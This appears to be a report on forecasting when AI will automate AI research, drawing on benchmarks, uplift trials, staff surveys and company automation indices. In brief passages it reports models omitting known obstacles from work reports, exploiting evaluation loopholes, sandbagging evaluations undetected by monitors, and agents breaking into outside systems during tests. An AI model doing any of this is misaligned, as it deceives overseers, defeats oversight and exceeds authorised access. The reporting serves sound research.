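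They also cite early evidence that AI is acquiring some research taste. In some situations, AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. This evidence is more relevant to the failures Kirgis and colleagues found than another engineering record would be. But picking the best idea from a list is easier than noticing that nothing on the list is worth the computing power, and researchers can't score a model's prediction about an experiment that nobody thought to run.

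### OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

OpenAI also uses research tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

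The April 2025 framework defines High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement. High means the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI R&D. One sign of it would be advancing by a model generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. High is therefore a milestone for assistance, and a company could reach it long before it would choose to keep its AI over its engineers. Critical is close to the strictest milestones that forecasters use.

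No test directly measures how much an assistant helps all the researchers in a company, so OpenAI relies on narrower tests. It ran five of them on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Test | Task | Comparison | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Experienced researchers, who took hours to days | Share solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | A baseline program | Correctness and speed |
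| NanoGPT | Train a small language model faster on one chip | The best human solution, at 72.38% | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw open-source model on a benchmark within five hours | A finished version of the same model | 0 for no improvement, 1 for matching the finished version or better |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 data-science competition problems | Strong solutions generated with extra computing | Percentile rank |

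The debugging test is the most realistic of the five. GPT-6 Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), below the level OpenAI treats as indicative of High. The test also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover bad behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. These tasks come closest to open-ended research.

A score of 78% on bugs that took researchers hours or days is high compared with the 46% that OpenAI estimated for its agents in October on everyday research tasks of two to four hours. Part of the gap is probably because OpenAI's test included only bugs that a researcher had already found and fixed, so each was known to have a solution. In ordinary work, some problems have no clean fix, and the person asking for help may have described them incorrectly.

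OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) separates the evaluations that inform the High rating for self-improvement from those included only for information. OpenAI concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol does not, a conclusion Mowshowitz (2026) quotes directly in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally deployed model to meet that threshold, so an internal model may have met it earlier.

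OpenAI's public models went from below High to High in about eleven weeks. Forecasters can use this to date one level of assistance, though OpenAI was rating its own model. It is little help in predicting when a model will reach Critical, because a High rating doesn't show how far a model is above the threshold, and one rating below the threshold and one above it aren't enough to calculate a rate of progress.

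OpenAI also found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles in reports on their work. This does limited damage when a task has a score, because anyone can rerun the code and check it. In open-ended research, people often have little besides the agent's own account of what it tried and what went wrong. If the agent leaves out problems, people have to check everything, which can use up much of the time the agent saved.

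### From a saturated test to a date

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that further progress no longer shows. Saturation shows that models can already do a certain kind of task, so forecasters can stop adding years to their timelines for it. In late 2024 it was reasonable to expect a delay because human experts pulled ahead of AI agents after eight hours on RE-Bench. Making the same argument now would require a test on which people still pull ahead.

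Once a test is saturated, its scores no longer show how fast models are improving. PostTrainBench Lite, for example, gives a score of 1 to a model whether it matches the finished version or far exceeds it. When a company switches to a harder test, scores fall and progress seems to start over. Forecasters can connect the two sets of scores only if someone runs the same models on both tests.

Scores on research tests also tend to overstate ability in real research, partly because tasks that can be scored automatically are easy to train on. Companies can let a model practise them millions of times. Cheating can also inflate scores. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use. In PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI uses a language model to check for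 invalid strategies and gives a score of 0 to the attempts it flags, but this check can miss some of them.

Tests can also understate a model's abilities. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. This shows that a model could hide an ability, but it is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra did so on the research tests.

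A forecaster who starts from when AI will saturate a benchmark has to add time for everything the benchmark leaves out. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecasting models estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and a superhuman coder. The saturation estimate could draw on a trend in benchmark results, but the estimates for the gaps depended much more on judgement.

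Labour uplift depends heavily on how much research work the tests leave out. Suppose AI can do all the research work that has a clear score, almost instantly, and none of the rest. At a company where scored work takes up 60% of researchers' time, labour uplift is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times. At a company where it takes up 95%, uplift is 20 times. Models at both companies could get perfect scores on every test in OpenAI's suite, so a forecaster could not tell from the scores which company had the greater uplift.

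## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers and engineers

Researchers also try to measure labour uplift directly in the workplace, but they can't observe how much the same person would have done in the same month without AI. Randomised trials compare tasks done with AI to similar tasks done without it, output studies compare what people produce before and after they start using AI, and surveys ask people to guess how much they would have done without it. Estimates from 2026 range from barely any gain to a twelvefold gain.

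### Randomised trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

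Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%, an uplift of 1.25. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown and judged that their experimental design was probably not the main cause.

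The slowdown finding is now out of date. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* pointed out at the time that the next Claude models might do better. The gap between what developers believed and the measured times still matters, because much of the evidence about AI companies comes from what their employees believe.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider mix of projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the newcomers' by 4%, or uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

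METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

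A trial's result can change a lot if developers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each without AI and 10% less time with it, and two tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours each with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, an uplift of about 3. If the developer submits only the eight shorter tasks, the trial finds an uplift of about 1.1. But 3 may be too high, since without AI the developer might have skipped the two longer tasks without harming the project.

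*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had a speedup of 25%. These estimates are all well below a doubling, but they exclude tasks that developers chose not to submit.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concludes that recent models speed developers up materially. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for all of their tasks or none. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up, and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect. A frontier company that ran such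 a trial would have to take AI away from some of its own researchers. Forecasters therefore rely mostly on output counts and surveys for these companies.

### Counting what people produce

Software companies keep a record of every change to their code, so output is easy to count. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, batches of code that a colleague reviews before they become part of the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline, so the company met its target by that measure.

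Human reviewers could not keep up with the growing number of pull requests, so the company kept pace by letting more of them skip human review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, and AI eventually wrote about 90% of them, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

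Whether this counts as a doubling depends on the quality of the code that nobody read. Pull requests that undo earlier ones rose to 1.4 times the baseline per developer, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so developers undid a smaller share of changes. That is encouraging, but it doesn't count bad changes that nobody has noticed. Data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI look worse. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), individual gains had persisted as of May 2026, but bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster.

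*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affected both coding activity and finished software. The study followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. MIT Sloan reports that this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. For the latest tools alone, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. The study also found somewhat more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

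The likely explanation is that people must still decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for releasing it. AI has sped up these steps less than it has sped up coding. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI is useless without extra human effort, and higher values mean that AI can replace people more easily. In a standard economic model with this elasticity, where the two inputs count equally and human effort stays fixed, output can rise by at most 26%, however much code AI writes. This limit is close to the increase in releases that the study found.

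Anthropic has a similar bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that its agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22%.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this implies for uplift. If researchers used to spend a fraction *β* of their time coding, AI multiplies their code output by *M*, and nothing else speeds up, his simplest model gives:

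uplift = *M*^*β*

With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, uplift is about 2.8. Kwa finds that the result barely depends on how well coding can replace other research work. If coding replaces other work poorly, an eightfold increase in code means coding must have become extremely fast, which frees up time for everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, coding would have to be 23 times as fast, researchers would spend only 17% of their time on it, and uplift would still be 2.75. If coding replaces other work well, researchers would spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup in coding would explain the eightfold increase.

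The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same applies at Anthropic, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold, and a more detailed version of Kwa's model gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies between tasks in a project. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone and notes that others at METR disagree.

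The GitHub data suggest that 2.5 is too high. Lines of code rose by 741%, to 8.4 times the earlier level, which is slightly more than the increase at Anthropic. Kwa's formula would convert that into an uplift of 2.9, but releases rose only 1.2-fold. Releases are a poor measure of research, where a script that runs one experiment and is never used again can still be worth writing. Even so, an eightfold increase in code is weak evidence that research output has more than doubled, because on GitHub it came with very little extra finished software.

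### Asking the people who do the work

Self-reports give the highest estimates of uplift. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 2x in early 2026 and about 4x in a spring survey. In October they put it at about 12x, double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, The Indian Express reports. These figures aren't strictly comparable. In May, METR (2026) noted that fewer than 20 people had answered the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the results for Claude Mythos Preview came from a Slack poll of 130 people.

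METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. The median answer was three times as long. METR also asked, in three different phrasings, how much more valuable their work was because of AI, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. The answers to the two questions can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but the dashboard may do little for the project.

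Some of the value estimates were also too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Another weakness is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

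METR discounted Anthropic's October polls partly because individual gains don't add up to a gain for the company. An engineer who writes five times as much code can honestly report a fivefold gain, but the team gains much less if three colleagues now spend their afternoons reviewing that code. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR calling the self-reports "challenging to interpret". In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

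Anthropic has also used staff surveys to argue that its models are safe. In its February 2026 risk report, it cited a survey of model use as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the report left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

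The flaws that prevent a quick staff survey from showing that AI is far from automating research also prevent a quick Slack poll from showing that it has made people 12 times as productive. METR still became more concerned as other evidence came in. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

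### Extrapolating the gain

Even rough estimates of uplift can produce a date if uplift follows a trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer this method to extrapolating time horizons. They use coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all, so uplift minus 1 is the gain from AI. If *U* is uplift now and *d* is the doubling time, uplift after a time *t* is:

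1 + (*U* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Suppose a company has an uplift of 1.5 and its gain doubles every five months. Over 15 months, the gain rises from 0.5 to 1, then 2, then 4, which brings uplift to 5.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave median estimates of 2 for coding uplift in August 2026 and 20 for the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder. His median estimate for the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1) was five months. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

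The evidence for a five-month doubling time is thin. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its release date. Kokotajlo then moves to five months, partly because he defers to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both suspect that the gain is growing more slowly. The workers METR surveyed put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. They expected an uplift of only 2.5 by March 2027, which would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

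Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. That is true if people always inflate the gain (the uplift above 1) by the same factor. If they instead inflate total uplift by 20%, reported uplifts of 1.25 and 4 correspond to true values of 1.04 and 3.33. The gain then grew from 0.04 to 2.33, which is nearly six doublings instead of 3.6, so a small error in an early survey can greatly change the trend. The exaggeration may well be growing too, because as AI improves, people use it for more tasks they would never have done by hand, and reports based on speed increasingly overstate the value of the work.

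The formula also can't describe a period when AI slows people down. An uplift of 0.84 is a gain of −0.16, and doubling a negative number never makes it positive. METR's returning developers went from an uplift below 1 to an uplift probably above 1 within about a year, which no steady doubling time can describe.

No company has an Automated Coder, so the uplift needed for the milestone is also a guess. The AI Futures Project's simulation gives a median of 32, which the forecasters lower to 20 because the simulation does not account for people using AI to do coding tasks less efficiently than humans would. An error here matters much less than an error in the required time horizon. Using 32 instead of 20 adds only 0.7 doublings, or three and a half months at Kokotajlo's rate, and using 100 would add a year. Lifland and Jurkovic's guesses about the required time horizon were more than six doublings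 apart.

Anthropic's October polls cast some doubt on using an uplift of 20 as the milestone. At five months per doubling, an uplift of 12 would reach 20 in about four months. Yet METR was told that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work. If the polls are accurate, a company can apparently get most of the way to an uplift of 20 while still depending heavily on its staff, so the milestone should be higher. Given the trials and output studies, however, the polls more likely exaggerate the uplift.

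Current uplift is the most important unknown, as the table shows for an Automated Coder at 20.

| Uplift now | Similar to | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Returning developers in METR's second trial | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers | 13 months | 18 months | 26 months |
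| 4 | Anthropic's spring survey | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| 12 | Anthropic's October polls | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The estimates come from different dates, so some of the differences may reflect real progress. If coding uplift was 1.22 in late 2025 and the gain doubled every five months, uplift would have reached about 1.8 by August 2026. That is close to Kokotajlo's 2 and to Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covers all AI R&D labour. The agreement is weaker evidence because Kokotajlo drew on Greenblatt's estimate and METR's trial for his own.

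## Counting the share of AI research that AI does inside the companies

A company can also track automation without guessing anyone's productivity. It lists the tasks that make up its research, records how much of each one AI does, and follows AI's overall share over time. If that share is rising towards 100%, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will get there.

The method needs a good list of tasks. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list for AI research alone, with more than 60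 tasks grouped into the six phases that OpenAI later adopted. Epoch split a task in two whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also divided tasks that call for research taste more finely, since people disagree most about those.

### Six levels of automation

Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. The table illustrates the levels with two of the jobs Epoch discusses: monitoring a training run and deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe (a method for refining a model after its main training).

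| Level | What AI does | Monitoring a training run | Deciding whether to scale up a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | An engineer watches the charts | Researchers decide from their own results |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The engineer asks what an error message means | AI tidies the memo that makes the case |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the charts | AI summarises the small-scale results |
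| 3, collaborates | Large chunks of the work under close direction | AI investigates a fault that the engineer points out | AI runs the comparisons that researchers request |
| 4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI finds the fault overnight and proposes a fix for approval | AI plans the comparisons and recommends a decision |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI repairs the run by itself | AI commits the chips by itself |

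Monitoring runs and deciding on the recipe were probably at different levels in 2026. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of run-monitoring tasks, which would fit level 3 or 4. But OpenAI wrote in September that people still decided which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system, so deciding on the recipe was probably at level 3 at most.

### Anthropic's index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index that applies Epoch's levels to its own research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model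 assigned the levels.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above in August, so at least 64% was at level 3 and less than 10% was below it. Anthropic found no measured part of its research at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, at that level, an AI would have to notice a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. METR's outside assessment in the autumn is consistent with this. According to a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, which ETV Bharat reproduces, one of the assessment's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

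Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, but EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still quoted the August figure in mid-October.

The rise from 1% to 26% may make the underlying change look more abrupt than it was, because the percentage counts only tasks that cross a threshold. Suppose that in February Anthropic's tasks were spread evenly between levels 3 and 4. If AI then improved by only about a quarter of a level on every task, a quarter of the tasks would cross into level 4.

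The index also can't be read directly as labour uplift, which depends on how much human time each level saves. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time that the work would take without AI. If work at level 4 still needs a tenth of that time, work at level 3 needs half, and AI saves nothing on the remaining 10%, then:

uplift = 1 / (0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.10) ≈ 2.2

If people spent no time on the work Claude leads, uplift would rise only to 2.4. If they spent a quarter of the original time on level 3 work instead of half, it would rise to 3.5. So in August, Anthropic's uplift probably depended much more on how well Claude collaborated than on the widely reported 26%.

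### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built its "automated research intern", which does clearly specified research under human direction. It had set that goal the previous autumn. Most of the supporting evidence OpenAI published was data on how its staff use coding agents.

At the start of 2026, the median researcher (ranked by agent use) used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Until June, the agents in the research organisation together ran for fewer hours than the people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

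Taken literally, that ratio means agents supplied three quarters of the hours, but their share of the research could be larger or smaller, because an agent may work much faster than a person on one task and spend a whole night failing at another. At Anthropic, agents' hours overtook people's in March, and Business Today reports that by August employees' interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees. However, agents there spend most of their session time waiting for a person.

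OpenAI's breakdown by phase is more useful. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into Epoch's categories and found that every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, and technical help and run monitoring also increased notably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. This is some evidence that agents had barely begun to do the work of the "decide" phase, but a plan takes far fewer words than a program, so the share of text would understate agents' role in planning even if they did all of it.

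Some of the growth in technical help replaced work that people used to do. Several teams at OpenAI had held office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of chips had grown as well, so the increase can't all be credited to agents.

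Frequent human intervention is the weakest point in the case for an AI intern. Between January and July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. By October, agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that long. If the intervention rate stayed the same, they finished fewer than one in five without help. An intern can need help, and Epoch's level 4 allows for a supervisor who corrects course. But OpenAI's definition describes tasks that the system can complete, which does not mean that it usually completes them.

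### Why the share of code is a poor guide

The most widely quoted measure of automation is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

The share of code that AI writes is the weakest of the company measures because it can be high when very little is automated. At level 2, AI could write 80% of the lines while a person decides what to write, directs every step and reviews all of the result. Code also belongs mainly to one of the six phases. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the constraint inside Anthropic. Raising the share from 80% to 95% would therefore lengthen the review queue without producing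 more research. A forecaster who extended the trend would predict that AI will write nearly all the code within months, but the company would still need its engineers.

### From a share to a date

Lifland and colleagues extend Anthropic's chart of automation levels and get a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. The extrapolation leaves out any speedup from automation itself, which would make the date earlier.

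The chart covers only a year, starting in August 2025 according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), and nearly all the growth in work that Claude leads came in the final six months. Because the period is so short, any projection depends largely on the choice of curve. The table compares four curves fitted to the same two values, 1% in February and 26% in August.

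| Curve | Share led by Claude in November 2026 | When Claude leads nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | Over 100% | Autumn 2026 |
| S-curve rising to 100% | 67% | About June 2027 (99%) |
| Straight line | 39% | Early 2028 |
| S-curve levelling off at 60% | 50% | Never |

The share cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100%. If it follows an S-curve that rises to 100%, its log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share, grow at a constant rate. The log-odds rose from −4.6 to −1.05 in six months, or about 0.59 a month, and at that rate would reach 4.6, a share of 99%, in June 2027. That date depends on the starting value. Anthropic reported "less than 1%" for February, and if the true figure was 0.1%, the curve is steeper and reaches 99% in February 2027.

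These dates are for level 4, where a person still supervises every task, so a company with all its research at level 4 would still need its researchers. A Superhuman AI Researcher would require most of the work to be at level 5. The share at level 5 has been zero throughout, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

One way around this is to assume that level 5 lags level 4 by as much as level 4 lags level 3. Work at level 3 or above had passed 90% by August. On the S-curve to 100%, level 4 reaches 90% about five and a half months later. If level 5 lags by another five and a half months, it reaches 99% in November 2027, which matches the date from Lifland and colleagues.

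The assumption about the delay is doubtful. Moving a task from level 3 to level 4 mostly requires a more capable AI, but moving it to level 5 also requires the company to stop checking the AI's work. By autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to check more, because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations, and OpenAI had found that its newest models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A one-year delay would move the date to mid-2028, and a two-year delay to mid-2029. An index of how companies use AI would also miss an AI that was able to work alone but wasn't allowed to.

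### The last tasks

No one can tell from the data so far where the S-curve will level off. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, writing in June about its broader trends, thought a stall unlikely because it saw no flattening yet. But that is weak evidence, because an S-curve accelerates until it is halfway to its ceiling. If the ceiling were 60%, growth would not begin to slow until the share passed 30%, and in August it was 26%.

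Forecasters' models make opposite assumptions about whether the automated share can reach 100%. In Kwa's METR model, it never does. In the AI Futures Project's model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the higher limit guarantees that the curve reaches 100% at some finite level of capability, after which AI does all the coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how two older models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%. If work that Claude leads counts as automated, Anthropic has only just passed 20%.

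The remaining tasks are probably harder for AI than the ones it already leads. AI tends to take the lead first on tasks that are easy to check, because companies can train it on them and because, as Redwood Research points out, it can keep working on them until its own checks pass. A forecaster who extends the early pace to the remaining tasks assumes that progress will be as fast without those advantages.

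But a company may not need to automate every task on the list. For example, Epoch says AI researchers could skip writing memos that summarise key findings if they had another way to share results. Epoch also accepts that AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, which a list of human tasks would miss. New tasks also appear, such as supervising agents, which hardly existed in 2024 and now takes up much more of Anthropic staff's time. Anthropic drew its own tasks from July 2026, so its index includes tasks that AI had created by then and excludes any that AI had already made unnecessary.

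### Letting a model grade its own maker

Anthropic's index also relies on Claude to judge Claude's work. A model reading Slack can find that an agent produced a working evaluation in an afternoon, but may miss the hour a researcher spent working out what to ask for. In its May review of Anthropic's staff survey, METR (2026) cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get people to give calibrated answers about AI's contribution. A model that reads what staff wrote has some of the same problem.

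In February, the judge classified less than 1% of the work as led by AI. If it routinely misclassified close collaboration as leadership, that share should have been much higher, provided that a good deal of work was already at level 3. This makes it unlikely that the judge consistently overrates AI's role, but it doesn't rule out errors that grow over time. As agents write more of the records themselves, and in more confident language, a judge could come to overrate their role.

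OpenAI's success rates have a similar weakness, because they are based on an AI classifier's labels of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, and those may well be the open-ended ones.

### What companies could measure instead

Epoch considers its ratings subjective and would like internal benchmarks to replace them. It also suggests asking researchers how much AI speeds up each task on the list. A researcher can probably judge the time saved debugging one kind of failure better than a twelvefold gain across a whole job. Averages over 60 separate answers would also show which tasks were slowing the rest.

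Epoch AI also proposes choosing real tasks from someone's job, having AI attempt them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. Because the tasks stay the same, a rising score would reflect better models rather than a change in what staff chose to delegate. The drawbacks are that an experienced person has to judge every attempt and that a fixed set of tasks gradually stops resembling the job.

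These measurements depend on what companies release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of researchers who wanted better indicators of automation, at a time when outsiders had to rely on patchy voluntary disclosures. Since then, OpenAI has called for a law requiring frontier companies to publicly track progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators monitor its key metrics. But the two companies' figures still can't be compared, because Anthropic uses Epoch's levels to rate tasks from its own records, while OpenAI uses Epoch's list to sort the text its agents produce. If both published how often people intervene in tasks of a given length, forecasters could track the move from level 4 to level 5 directly, instead of estimating its speed from that of an earlier step.

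## Measuring whether AI progress itself has sped up

Agents can run for more hours and lead more tasks without the next model arriving any sooner. To test whether progress has sped up, researchers plot the capability of successive models against time and look for a change in slope. They use an index that combines many benchmarks because models saturate any single one before it provides enough years of data.

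### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the kind of statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, both on the same scale. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch fits *C*, *D* and *a* for all models and benchmarks together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. If GPT-4 shares some tests with o1, and o1 shares others with GPT-6 Astra, Epoch can compare GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra even if no single test suits both. Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

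Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an *a* of 0.2. A model at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 88%, and one at 160 would score 98%. Anyone watching only this benchmark would think progress was slowing. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160, the step from 150 to 160 would raise the score from 12% to 50%. Every ten-point step on the index represents the same amount of progress.

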